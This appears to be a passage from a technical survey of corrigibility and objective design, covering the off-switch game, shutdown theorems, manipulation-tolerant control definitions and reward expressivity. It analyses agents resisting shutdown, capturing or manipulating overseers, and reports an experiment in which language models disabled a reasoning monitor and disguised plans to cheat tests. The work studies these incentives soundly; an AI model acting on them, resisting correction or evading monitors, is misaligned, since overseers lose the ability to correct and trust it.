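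Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability p and −10 otherwise, and shutdown is worth 0. The person makes the wrong decision with probability ε (epsilon), whether the action is good or bad. Then

act = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

defer = 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε)

defer − act = 10(1 − p − ε)

If p is at least 0.5, acting is at least as good as switching off, and deferring beats acting exactly when 1 − p is greater than ε. So the agent defers if it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. The table uses ε = 0.1.

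| Agent's confidence, p | Act | Defer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | Defer |
| 0.7 | 4 | 6 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | Act |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | Act |

Deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than acting, but its advantage, 10(1 − p), shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain. If the person sometimes errs, deferring becomes worse than acting before the agent is certain.

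The agent may be overconfident. If it believes that p is 0.99 when only 60% of such actions are good, it acts and earns 2 on average, while deferring would have earned 5. Correction matters most when an agent has learned the wrong idea of what people want, but this objective gives the agent no reason to accept correction if it is sure of itself.

Deferring becomes more attractive when a bad action would do more harm. If a bad action has a value of −1,000 instead of −10, an agent with p = 0.99 expects −0.1 from acting and about 7.9 from deferring. People may also block good actions more or less often than they allow bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) proves that, for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

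The original game rules out manipulation because the agent can't talk to the human. If it could, making the person a better judge would always raise the value of deferring. But at p = 0.95, persuading them to approve everything is worth 9, the same as disabling the switch, while deferring to their own judgement is worth 8.5. The agent therefore does better by persuading them to approve everything, unless it can cut their error rate below 0.05.

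### When the person errs or sees only part of the situation

An agent that defers might still ignore the answer. Suppose p is 0.95, ε is 0.1, and the person has said "stop". By Bayes's rule, the chance that the action is good is now

0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

so the agent still expects to gain by acting. The threshold is the same as before, because an order to stop changes the agent's mind only if 1 − p is greater than ε. Smitha Milli and colleagues examined obedience to imperfect people in 2017. As Carey and Everitt summarise the result, agents that learn a person's preferences may ignore instructions from someone who is less than fully rational. By its own estimate, the agent is doing the person a favour.

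People can also lack information even when they reason perfectly. Garber and colleagues extended the game to cases where the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation. According to Nayebi, they found that giving the human more information can make the assistant less willing to wait, because the decision to wait itself conveys information.

For example, suppose an assistant wants to run a program. Only the assistant knows whether the program is version A or version B, and only the person can find out which of three computers it will run on. All six combinations are equally likely, and the assistant can't tell the person which version it has.

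| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | −4 | 6 | −3 |
| Version B | −1 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose the person can recognize computer 1 but can't tell the other two apart. The best plan is for the assistant always to ask and for the person to refuse only on computer 1, which gives a total of 9 over the six cases. Now suppose the person can identify all three computers. If the assistant always asks, the total is still 9. But if it asks only about version A and runs version B without asking, the person knows that any question is about version A and approves it only on computer 2. The total rises to 11, with 6 from version A and 5 from version B, so the better plan lets the person decide less often even though they know more.

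If the assistant could tell the person which version it had, asking every time would give 12 and again be the best plan, though this depends on the assistant telling the truth.

### Override as a cost

An agent that is completely sure of its goal and its own judgement is the limiting case of the off-switch game. With p = 1, it loses 10ε by deferring and gains nothing. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) builds a general argument on this kind of agent. It calls a goal settled if the agent sees no chance that an override would correct either the goal or the agent's errors in pursuing it. Such an agent expects only a loss from any override that could make it fall short. If success is worth 100 points and there is a 5% chance that people will stop the agent first, their power to do so lowers its expected score by 5 points.

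An AI whose goal is to maximise human welfare still faces this loss. It has no reason to kill everyone, but it may have a reason to make sure nobody uses the override. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 8 billion can overrule the AI, and the population's total welfare is worth 100 points. Even if capturing these overseers destroyed all of their welfare, the AI would lose 0.0000125 points and recover up to 5.

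This comparison assumes that welfare adds up across people and that only the captured overseers are harmed. It also assumes that the best result the goal allows is as large as the population's total welfare, which Clark stipulates without evidence. The argument establishes only that the agent has an incentive. Depending on the drawbacks of each option, the agent might comply, make itself indispensable, influence the overseers or remove them. Clark also says that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are in real systems. An agent that expects oversight to catch its mistakes would value keeping it.

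### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asked which features of an agent's preferences make it interfere with a shutdown button. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the set-up, the agent can press the button, leave it alone or prevent a press, and each choice changes the probability of shutdown. Thornley's conditions include the following:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
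- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- It satisfies a weakened version of the independence axiom, a standard rule that connects preferences between outcomes with preferences between gambles on them.
- It plans by backward induction, working out its last decision first.

Under all six of his conditions, the agent chooses according to its preferences between the gambles that its actions produce. Suppose it values running at 10 and shutdown at 4, and preventing a press of the button would cut the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%. Preventing the press raises its expected value from 7 to 9.4, so it does so, and would give up as much as 2.4 to do it. An agent that valued shutdown more than running would press the button itself.

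Exact indifference to shutdown would avoid this, but the agent would lose its usefulness. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down and curing a patient, and also between shutting down and shuffling papers. If its preferences are complete, meaning it ranks every pair of options or considers them exactly equal, it must be indifferent between curing the patient and shuffling papers.

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a job as a teacher and a job as a nurse, and adding £10 to one salary would not decide it, as it would if they were exactly indifferent. Thornley wants agents to lack a preference in this way between histories of different lengths. The agent can then prefer curing the patient to shuffling papers over the same period, but have no preference between either of them and an earlier shutdown. It has no reason to give anything up for extra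 time, because doing so makes things worse at each length and it has no preference for the extra time itself.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a similar target within an assistance game. Blocking a shutdown the person wants, or causing one they don't want, must always be worse for the agent than complying. Preferences about shutdown must also be independent of preferences about tasks.

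In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson objects that Thornley's proposal can reduce performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility. The agent compares only histories of equal length, so when it compares long ones, it treats surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed, even if the chance is tiny. It may therefore make sacrifices for a very unlikely future.

The proposal also doesn't prevent most manipulation. It removes the agent's reason to give anything up for influence over the button, but the agent could still influence it when that requires no sacrifice. Frightening someone into choosing plan A doesn't change how long an insurance assistant runs, so its preferences over histories of that length still apply.

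### Defining control through the person's decision

Carey and Everitt define control without referring to the agent's motives. In their main example, developers train a chatbot to maximise the time a user spends with it. It can undermine the user's control by manipulating their decision to leave, or by opening a new window after they tell it to stop. A policy is "shutdown instructable" if it satisfies three conditions:

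- **Obedience:** the agent, along with any helpers it has created, shuts down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given the information they have, they should expect to be worse off if the agent continues.
- **Caution:** if the agent shuts down, the person's expected value is at least 0, a neutral level.

Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that no sensible person would dare to turn it off.

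Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent gives the person an expected value of at least 0. Suppose continuing is equally likely to be worth 6, 1 or −9, shutdown is worth 0, and the person can tell which case they are in. An agent nobody can stop is worth −2/3 on average. If the person asks for shutdown in the third case and the agent obeys, the average is 7/3. The general proof works the same way, because a vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse, and an obedient agent then shuts down.

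Carey and Everitt say that such an agent cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. The definition may not guarantee this, because it requires only that people respond sensibly to the information they have. The judge in the courtroom example did so, and the prosecutor still got most of what he wanted. Suppose continuing is worth +1 to a user in 30% of cases and −1 in the rest, and the agent chooses which tests of itself to run. It can copy the prosecutor's method and continue in 60% of cases with the user's consent. The user's expected value is then 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, which satisfies the theorem, but it would be 0.3 with full information.

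Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the definition allows other kinds of manipulation. An agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because the overall effect is good. The theorem therefore assumes only one part of non-manipulation, that the agent keeps the person vigilant.

They also propose an algorithm that maximises any reward subject to the three conditions. The algorithm works if some policy meets all three, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the value of each outcome to the person. A developer who knew that could have the agent maximise that value directly. Approximations such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits might help, but the proofs require vigilance with probability 1.

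### An agent that manipulates people and decodes their answers

An agent can serve a person's wants without leaving the person in control. Under one of Carey and Everitt's policies, the chatbot manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down whenever it should. But if a user comes to care only about being obeyed, this policy gives them a utility of −1, while shutdown would give them 0.

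Carey and Everitt call a policy non-obstructive if people do at least as well with it as with shutdown, even if what they want and how they give orders change. They prove that obedient policies that ensure vigilance, and only those, pass this test for every change that leaves people vigilant. The chatbot that reverses orders fails because it isn't obedient.

Two models show why this matters for agents that learn what people want. A person wants option 0, 1 or 2, each with equal probability, and reports it accurately if the agent doesn't manipulate them. In the first model, manipulation makes them report the next number up, with 2 wrapping round to 0, so someone who wants 0 says 1. The agent can recover the 0 by adding 2 to the reported number and wrapping round again. It can therefore manipulate the person and still deliver what they wanted.

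In the second model, manipulation shifts the answer by two places. Someone who wants 0 says 2, and an agent that relies on the first model adds 2 and delivers 1. The paper describes this second person as reporting accurately, but the policy it gives as optimal fits a shift of two.

An agent that maximises the person's expected value picks whichever decoding rule fits the model it considers more likely. The person gets more than 2/3 if the agent is right about the model, but −2/3, which is worse than shutdown, if it is wrong. An agent that leaves the person alone and does what they say gets them 2/3 in both models. So even an agent whose objective consists of the person's own wants will choose to manipulate them when it trusts its model of how manipulation works.

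### Ranking deference above everything else

Nayebi rewards deference directly instead of relying on the agent's uncertainty. He first proves that a single reward summed over time cannot meet all five requirements he takes from Soares and colleagues in every environment of a certain kind. These environments have an off action that gives a reward of 0 forever, an action that permanently replaces the reward with a constant more than twice its normal maximum, and disasters that the reward function scores as positive. Because the set-up fixes these rewards in advance, the result does not rule out a single reward function that rewards obedience.

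Nayebi's solution ranks the five goals described at the start by giving them unequal weights. For example, the weights could be 10 for deference, 7 for access to the switch, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 1 for the task, with task rewards between −1 and 1. The deference score is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it, so waiting scores 20 points more on deference. Waiting can lose at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points on truthfulness, low impact and the task combined, and it leaves the switch working. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal policy under such weights waits for approval, tells no lies and preserves the switch.

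The proof doesn't depend on the person being rational, because the agent is rewarded for waiting whatever they answer. But waiting doesn't guarantee a good result, and Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor net benefit implies the other. In the off-switch game with p = 0.3, an agent that always waits for a person who approves everything gives that person −4 on average. With p = 0.95, an agent that acts without asking gives them 9 on average but leaves them no control.

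Nayebi assumes Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution to guarantee a net benefit. His truthfulness goal rules out false statements, and he argues that the low-impact goal blocks true statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes. The theorem therefore proves that the agent will not lie, but the agent could still manipulate someone with the one-sided account of the insurance plans, since every sentence in it may be true and the person can probably change plans next year.

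Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to goals that the agent has learned imperfectly, but this extension is much weaker than the single-round theorem. It requires a margin between the weights that is possible only if the agent values each round at less than one ninth of the round before. The bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. If each round counts for a tenth as much as the one before, the bound for ten rounds multiplies the agent's error by about 1.1 billion, before other factors. The extension guarantees a net benefit only if the task reward in every safe round equals its maximum and the error is zero.

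Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. The proof, in Nayebi's longer version, uses an agent that runs a given computer program and misbehaves only if that program finishes. Anyone with a perfect checker for agents could then find out whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved to be impossible. Developers can still verify particular agents, or restrict the kinds of agent they build. Nayebi shows that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible, though they don't cover what happens afterwards.

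### Rewarding the agent as though it had refused

Hudson's transformation can change how almost any goal treats updates, including shutdown. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for reaching a target. The direct path crosses a tile that sends a shutdown request half the time. The agent can first detour to a button that disables these requests, but the detour loses it 2 points. Hudson also lets the agent refuse requests without losing points.

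| Route and response | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Detour to the button, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Detour to the button, accept requests | 8 | 8.1 |
| Direct, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent has no penalty for refusing to shut down, so it gains nothing from the detour. The transformed goal rewards each route as if the agent had refused, even when it accepts, and adds a small bonus (here 0.1) for accepting. The best choice is now to go straight to the target and accept any request to shut down. The agent receives this reward when it chooses an action and ignores all later rewards, so it gains nothing by staying on.

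Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until someone requests an update. He assumes that the original goal places no value on which goals the agent has. For the performance result, he also assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent is pursuing. An extended version covers agents that the first one creates, but the developer has to know which actions would create incorrigible ones.

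The transformation discourages the agent from preventing updates only when doing so lowers its score. Suppose two replies would each earn 10 points, but one also makes the user too trusting to ask for a shutdown. Both score 10.1 if the agent accepts requests, so it has no reason to choose the honest one. If the manipulative reply earned 10.5 on the original goal, it would score 10.6 and the agent would choose it. In a footnote, Hudson acknowledges the problem with ties and advises developers to make sure that disrupting the update system always lowers the agent's score. Hudson relies on the original goal to keep people informed enough to request updates, so the theorem does not prove that the agent won't manipulate them.

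Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which they could do only by cheating. They knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw they intended to cheat. When they learned that they could disable the monitor, models with the ordinary goal did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% for models with the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, so the benefit depended on the monitor catching them, which it did in 99.9% of cases.

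## Can one objective express the trade-off, for one person or for many?

An agent that always accepts shutdown still makes many other decisions, and in each it can do more for the person or leave more to them. Even if developers could measure helpfulness and respect for choice accurately, they would still have to combine the two scores into a single objective, and how they combine them limits which compromises the agent can choose.

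### When a weighted sum misses the compromise

Consider three ways an assistant could handle someone's insurance.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Respect for choice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a plan for the person | 10 | 0 |
| Choose a plan, but let the person change it | 4 | 4 |
| Leave everything to the person | 0 | 10 |

If the weight on helpfulness is w and the weight on respect is 1 − w, the two extreme policies score 10w and 10(1 − w), and the compromise scores 4. One of the extremes always scores at least 5, so the compromise never has the highest score. If the compromise scored 6 on both measures, it would have the highest score for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

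Tossing a coin between the extremes gives an average of 5 on both measures, which beats the compromise. A defender of the weighted sum could make this argument, and it is a good one if only averages matter. But a person may well prefer an assistant that always lets them change its choice to one that takes control of a random half of their decisions.

Developers could instead maximise helpfulness and require average respect of at least 4. The best policy is then a lottery that overrides the person 60% of the time and leaves everything to them otherwise. Its average respect is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and its average helpfulness is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The compromise also meets the requirement, but its helpfulness is only 4.

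Requiring respect of at least 4 on every occasion rules out the override, and the compromise then beats the remaining policy by 4 to 0. A single score can express this rule by subtracting 100 points whenever respect falls below 4. The override then scores −90, the compromise 4 and the third policy 0.

The stricter rule allows no exceptions, even when a small infringement would prevent a disaster. It may also be impossible to satisfy. If every available action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally going against the person's wishes, no policy is certain to follow the rule. Developers then have to choose an acceptable probability of failure, and an assistant could stay within that limit while deliberately overriding the person when doing so is most useful.

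### Weights that adjust themselves

Developers often combine a requirement with the main objective in a weighted sum so that standard training methods can handle it. But *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes that there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the result it produces, so tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the original problem.

A common solution is to let the weight λ on respect rise when the agent falls short of the requirement and fall when the agent exceeds it:

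new λ = λ − η × (respect − 4), or 0 if this is negative

Here η (eta) sets the size of each adjustment to λ. In the insurance example, the assistant overrides the person when λ is below 1, which raises λ by 4η, and leaves everything to them when λ is above 1, which lowers λ by 6η. So λ stays close to 1, and the assistant overrides the person about 60% of the time and never chooses the compromise.

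No fixed weight would reliably produce even this lottery. When λ is exactly 1, the two extremes tie, and the objective doesn't determine how often the assistant should choose each. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Choosing at random between the available moves solves the problem, but no fixed weights make the agent learn a policy that meets both requirements.

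They therefore make the current weights part of the state and keep adjusting them while the agent runs. They prove that the agent meets every requirement in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward. The proof assumes, among other things, that some policy can meet all the requirements by some margin. The guarantee covers only long-run averages, so an assistant could override someone for weeks and make up for it later.

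### Where to apply the rule

Another natural idea is to maximise the smaller of the two scores. The result depends on when the assistant compares them. The table gives totals over ten occasions, and the assistant chooses the highest in each row.

| When the assistant takes the smaller score | Always compromise | Toss a coin once, then repeat one extreme | Alternate between the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
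| After averaging over all possible histories | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| At the end of each history | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| On each occasion | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the scores at the end of each history rules out the single coin toss but still lets the assistant override the person on every other occasion. Only comparing them on each occasion selects the compromise.

A comparison on each occasion is also the only one of the three that an ordinary reward function can generally express. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward function, which scores each step from the current state and action alone. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider objectives that rank policies by their expected totals on several reward functions. They prove that a single Markov reward function can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those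 totals. Except in trivial cases, a Markov reward function therefore can't express a threshold on average respect, a rule that maximises the smaller total, or a strict priority. The result doesn't apply to the penalty of 100 points, because the penalty depends on the respect score on each occasion rather than the expected total.

They find a similar limit for caution. Suppose one assistant always leaves five decisions a month to the person, and another leaves eleven or none with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 5.5 to 5. Developers could favour the first by scoring the square root of the total, which gives average scores of 2.2 for the first and 1.7 for the second. But no Markov reward function can give every possible history the square root of its original total. The proof assumes that each step counts for at least half as much as the one before, an assumption that nearly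 always holds in practice.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express. This holds for each of the three kinds of task they consider: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories.

An adaptation of one of their examples shows why. Every day a person decides what to eat and how to travel. The assistant should take over exactly one of these decisions, and it doesn't matter which. Let a be the reward for taking over the food decision and b the reward for leaving it to the person. Let c and d be the corresponding rewards for the travel decision.

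| | Take over travel | Leave travel |
|---|---|---|
| Take over food | a + c (unacceptable) | a + d (acceptable) |
| Leave food | b + c (acceptable) | b + d (unacceptable) |

The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards are.

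The assistant needs to remember what it has already done that day. If the state records whether the assistant has taken over a decision, the reward for the next decision can depend on that. A reward machine does this by tracking chosen features of the past and switching between reward functions based on them. The developer has to know which features matter, because an agent that remembers everything faces too many possible histories to learn from.

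Skalse and Abate point out that, despite these results, a reward function can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. A developer could give the agent a point whenever it takes the action that policy would take. But the developer would already need to know the right action in every state. This method also doesn't ensure a sensible ranking of imperfect policies, and training a complex agent usually produces an imperfect one.

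Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function for a task or report that none exists. The algorithms require a finite environment that the developer knows completely. Even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them. In their experiments with small random environments, some tasks were inexpressible under nearly all the conditions they tried, and more were inexpressible when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

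### Could she have chosen otherwise?

Respect for choice depends partly on what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. Suppose a woman chooses plan A and gets it. In one case she could have switched to plan B, and in another the form's "change plan" button was broken. If she never tried the button, the records of the two cases are identical, but she had a choice only in the first.

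Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on what is possible and not only on what happens. Their example is telling an agent to always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. They define a modal reward function as one that takes the environment's transition function as an extra input. In any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks policies the same way as the modal one. But no single ordinary reward function does so in every environment, unless the modal part makes no difference.

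For a single insurance website, a developer could list every page from which the woman can still change her plan and reward the assistant for staying on those pages. An assistant that works across thousands of websites would need a new list for each. Algorithms exist for some modal tasks, including several that avoid side effects, but they require the agent to have a model of what is possible in its environment.

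Even a modal reward misses part of what people mean by a choice. Suppose the button works, but the assistant would reverse any change she made. The obstacle is then the assistant's policy, not the environment. An ordinary reward function can penalise the reversal, but if she would try to change her plan one time in 1,000, the expected penalty is only a thousandth of its full size. If she would never try, the penalty has no effect. Abel and colleagues likewise note that the reward an agent earns can't distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

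### What richer objectives cost

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. For every pair, it determines whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. It concludes that none of the 17 is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. The table gives some of its results and adds Skalse and Abate's modal rewards.

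| Type of objective | What it adds to a Markov reward | Limit or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Memory of chosen features of the past | The developer has to choose the features |
| Linear temporal logic | Conditions such as "always" and "eventually" | A history can only pass or fail |
| Any function of a whole history, averaged over histories | Compromises that depend on everything that happened | Cannot express a target such as "with a probability of at least 50%" |
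| Any function of several expected totals | Targets for probabilities and averages | May need a separate reward function for every possible transition |
| Modal reward | What could have happened | Needs a model of the environment |
| Any function of the policy itself | What the agent would do in situations that never arise | Probably impractical to optimise in general |

A developer who picks a type of objective because it can express one requirement may therefore be unable to express another. Linear temporal logic can express the rule that an assistant must never override someone. But if outcomes are certain, it can't rank the three insurance policies in a strict order, because it allows only two grades. The comparison covers finite environments and policies that depend only on the current state. Subramani and colleagues say many, but not all, of their results also hold for agents that remember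 the past.

### When strict priority fits in one number

Some people would reject any exchange rate between helpfulness and respect. They would rank policies by respect first and use helpfulness only to break ties, as Nayebi does with his five ranked goals. A single number can sometimes express this. If respect is always a whole number and helpfulness is between 0 and 10, then

score = 11 × respect + helpfulness

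always gives the right order, because one unit of respect is worth more than the whole range of helpfulness.

This stops working when respect can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, as it can when policies involve chance. Let respect be the probability that the assistant does not override the person. One assistant never overrides anyone but gives no help, so it scores 1 for respect and 0 for helpfulness. Another gives full help but overrides people with probability δ (delta), so it scores 1 − δ and 10. Strict priority favours the first assistant however small δ is. With a weight of M on respect, though, the second one wins whenever

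δ < 10 / M

If M is a million, this happens when δ is below 1 in 100,000. A larger M shrinks the range of errors but never removes it.

Subramani and colleagues note that some strict priorities cannot be represented by any numerical score, even a nonlinear one. Suppose respect always takes priority over help and can have any value from 0 to 1. Each level of respect would need its own interval of scores, from no help to full help, and the intervals could not overlap. There are uncountably many levels of respect, but only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the number line.

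A weighted objective may still pick the right best policy even when its full ranking is wrong. In a finite environment, a large enough weight on the higher-priority goal selects the policy that strict priority would rank first, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. But the developer may not know how large the weight has to be, and the objective may still rank imperfect policies in the wrong order.

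Another option is to replace the single number with a list of numbers, which the agent compares one at a time in order of priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study rewards of this kind in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Ordinary utility theory rules them out with an axiom called continuity. If someone prefers good help to no help, and no help to an override, continuity requires that some gamble between good help and an override be exactly as good to them as no help. A person whose strict priority is avoiding overrides would refuse every such gamble. Shakerinava and colleagues show that optimal policies for these rewards keep many useful properties that optimal policies under constraints lack.

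Lists still have a practical problem. If measurements of respect contain small random errors, exact ties almost never occur, so helpfulness almost never matters. A developer could treat nearly equal scores as ties, such as those that differ by less than 0.07, but then the ranking can put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

| Policy | Respect | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0 |
| Y | 0.95 | 5 |
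| Z | 0.90 | 10 |

Y beats X and Z beats Y on helpfulness, but X beats Z on respect. Whichever policy the assistant picks, its own rule ranks another higher.

### Two readers and one book

With several people, such a circle can appear even when everyone's preferences are consistent and every measurement is exact. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in 1970 with an example about a novel. In one version, Edith thinks the novel is indecent, Leo is keen to read it, and there is only one copy.

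| | Edith's ranking | Leo's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Edith reads it |
| Middle | Edith reads it | Leo reads it |
| Worst | Leo reads it | Nobody reads it |

Edith would rather read it herself than let it corrupt Leo. Leo would most enjoy knowing that Edith had to read it. Suppose we want a rule that ranks outcomes for the group and meets three conditions:

- It works whatever preferences people have.
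- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does the group.
- At least two people each have a private choice, meaning a pair of outcomes that the group must rank as that person does.

Edith's private choice is whether she reads the book or nobody does, so "nobody" must rank above "Edith". Leo's is whether he reads it or nobody does, so "Leo" must rank above "nobody". Both of them prefer "Edith" to "Leo", so "Edith" must rank above "Leo". Together these give

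Edith > Leo > nobody > Edith

and no outcome is best.

The problem also arises when the two private choices share no outcome. Suppose one person decides between w and x, and another between y and z. The first person ranks the outcomes z, w, x, y from best to worst, and the second ranks them x, y, z, w. The first person's choice puts w above x, and the second person's puts y above z. Both prefer x to y and z to w, so the group's ranking is the cycle w > x > y > z > w. If two people have the same pair as their private choice, the rule is impossible whenever they disagree about that pair.

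More information about Edith and Leo would not help an AI that picks outcomes, because the proof assumes that their rankings are known. A weighted sum avoids the circle by breaking one of the conditions. Suppose each person gives 10 points to their best outcome, 5 to the middle one and 0 to the worst. The totals are 15 if Edith reads the book, 10 if nobody does and 5 if Leo does, so the AI makes Edith read it. If the AI subtracts more than 10 points from an outcome's total for each private choice that outcome overrides, it gives the book to Leo, although both would rather Edith read it. Any other rule that ranks outcomes without circles, including one that protects the people with the least power, must also break at least one of the conditions.

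### Do the replies to Sen help an AI?

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people can waive their rights. If Edith insists on not reading the book, Leo will read it, which is the outcome she wants least, so she has a reason to give up her private choice. If she does, "Edith reads it" comes first and the ranking no longer goes in a circle.

This could help an AI that asks Edith and accepts her answer. But Edith may have a reason to waive her right and still not waive it, so an AI that assumes her consent overrides her. An AI rewarded when both people get an outcome they prefer would also have an incentive to talk her into waiving it. Edith may also change her mind once Leo has given up the book, because she would then prefer that nobody read it. The AI would have to decide whether to hold her to the agreement.

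Robert Nozick, another philosopher, replied in the same year that rights permit people to do certain things rather than rank outcomes, and any group decision has to work with whatever those people choose. On this view, Edith declines the book and Leo reads it without violating anyone's rights. Both would prefer a different outcome, but on Nozick's view the AI has to accept this one.

Nozick's reply works for an AI that offers the book to each person and follows their choice. It works less well for an AI that selects outcomes from a ranking, because the outcome "Leo reads it" could result from a free choice or an order. The objective would have to include how the outcome came about and what else Leo could have done, which reintroduces the modal condition. The AI can also influence the result by deciding whom to ask first and what to tell them.

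A developer could also have the AI ignore preferences about other people's private lives. If Edith cared only about her own reading and Leo only about his, the circle would not arise. But the developer would have to decide which preferences count as meddling, and few people would want an AI to ignore a parent's wishes about what a young child reads.

### Leaving the objective uncertain

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes with certainty. He bases this on theorems in which principles that each seem plausible together rank outcomes in a circle. His examples come from population ethics, where principles about how many people should exist, and how well off they should be, contradict one another.

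One alternative is a partial ranking, which leaves some comparisons open. Eckersley proves that such a ranking must leave at least two comparisons in the circle open if it reverses none of them. For example, leaving only Edith's private choice open would not work, because if "Edith" ranks above "Leo" and "Leo" above "nobody", then "Edith" must rank above "nobody", which is the opposite of her choice.

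An AI could instead assign probabilities to several complete rankings. Every complete ranking has to reverse at least one comparison in the circle. So if the circle has n comparisons, their probabilities of reversal add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. For Edith and Leo, the AI can reach this limit by giving a probability of one third to each of these rankings:

- Edith > Leo > nobody
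- Leo > nobody > Edith
- nobody > Edith > Leo

Each of the three conditions then holds with a probability of two thirds.

The AI still has to act, and Eckersley suggests several options, such as asking for supervision, choosing at random or looking for a clearly better action, but admits that none is ideal. Under one rule, the AI takes the action most likely to be best if that likelihood exceeds the next action's by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. With Edith and Leo, the three outcomes are equally likely to be best, so the AI would ask.

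He also offers two conjectures about power, without proving either. The first is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. The off-switch game gives some reason to doubt the second, because its agent defers only while it expects the person's decision to be better than its own. That conjecture also depends on the agent's decision rule, because an agent that attaches scores to its possible rankings and maximises the average score is again maximising a single number with complete confidence.

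### Choices with no exchange rate

An agent may face a hard choice even when it has no uncertainty to resolve. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, considers incommensurable options, meaning neither is better and they are not equally good. The teaching and nursing jobs in the last section are an example, because adding £10 to one salary wouldn't settle the choice. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test.

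Wang argues that agents built as optimisers can't recognise hard choices. A weighted sum assigns every option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. The main alternative, Pareto optimisation, removes an option if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. All three insurance policies remain after this step. But options can also remain when the person considers them equal or clearly prefers one, so having several options left doesn't show that the choice is hard.

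Wang tentatively proposes giving an agent several reward functions, each with a different acceptable set of weights, and treating a choice as hard if the functions rank the options differently. For example, one function might put a weight of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on respect, while another reverses those weights.

| Policy | Score with 0.3 on helpfulness | Score with 0.7 on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
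| Choose a plan for the person | 3 | 7 |
| Choose a plan, but let the person change it | 4 | 4 |
| Leave everything to the person | 7 | 3 |
| Toss a coin between the two extremes | 5 | 5 |

The two reward functions rank every pair of the original policies differently. They would still do so if the helpfulness of choosing a plan rose from 10 to 10.5, so the choice passes the small-improvement test. But both rank the coin toss above the compromise. With several weighted sums, the agent can detect that the choice is hard, but the sums don't represent the objection to overriding someone at random.

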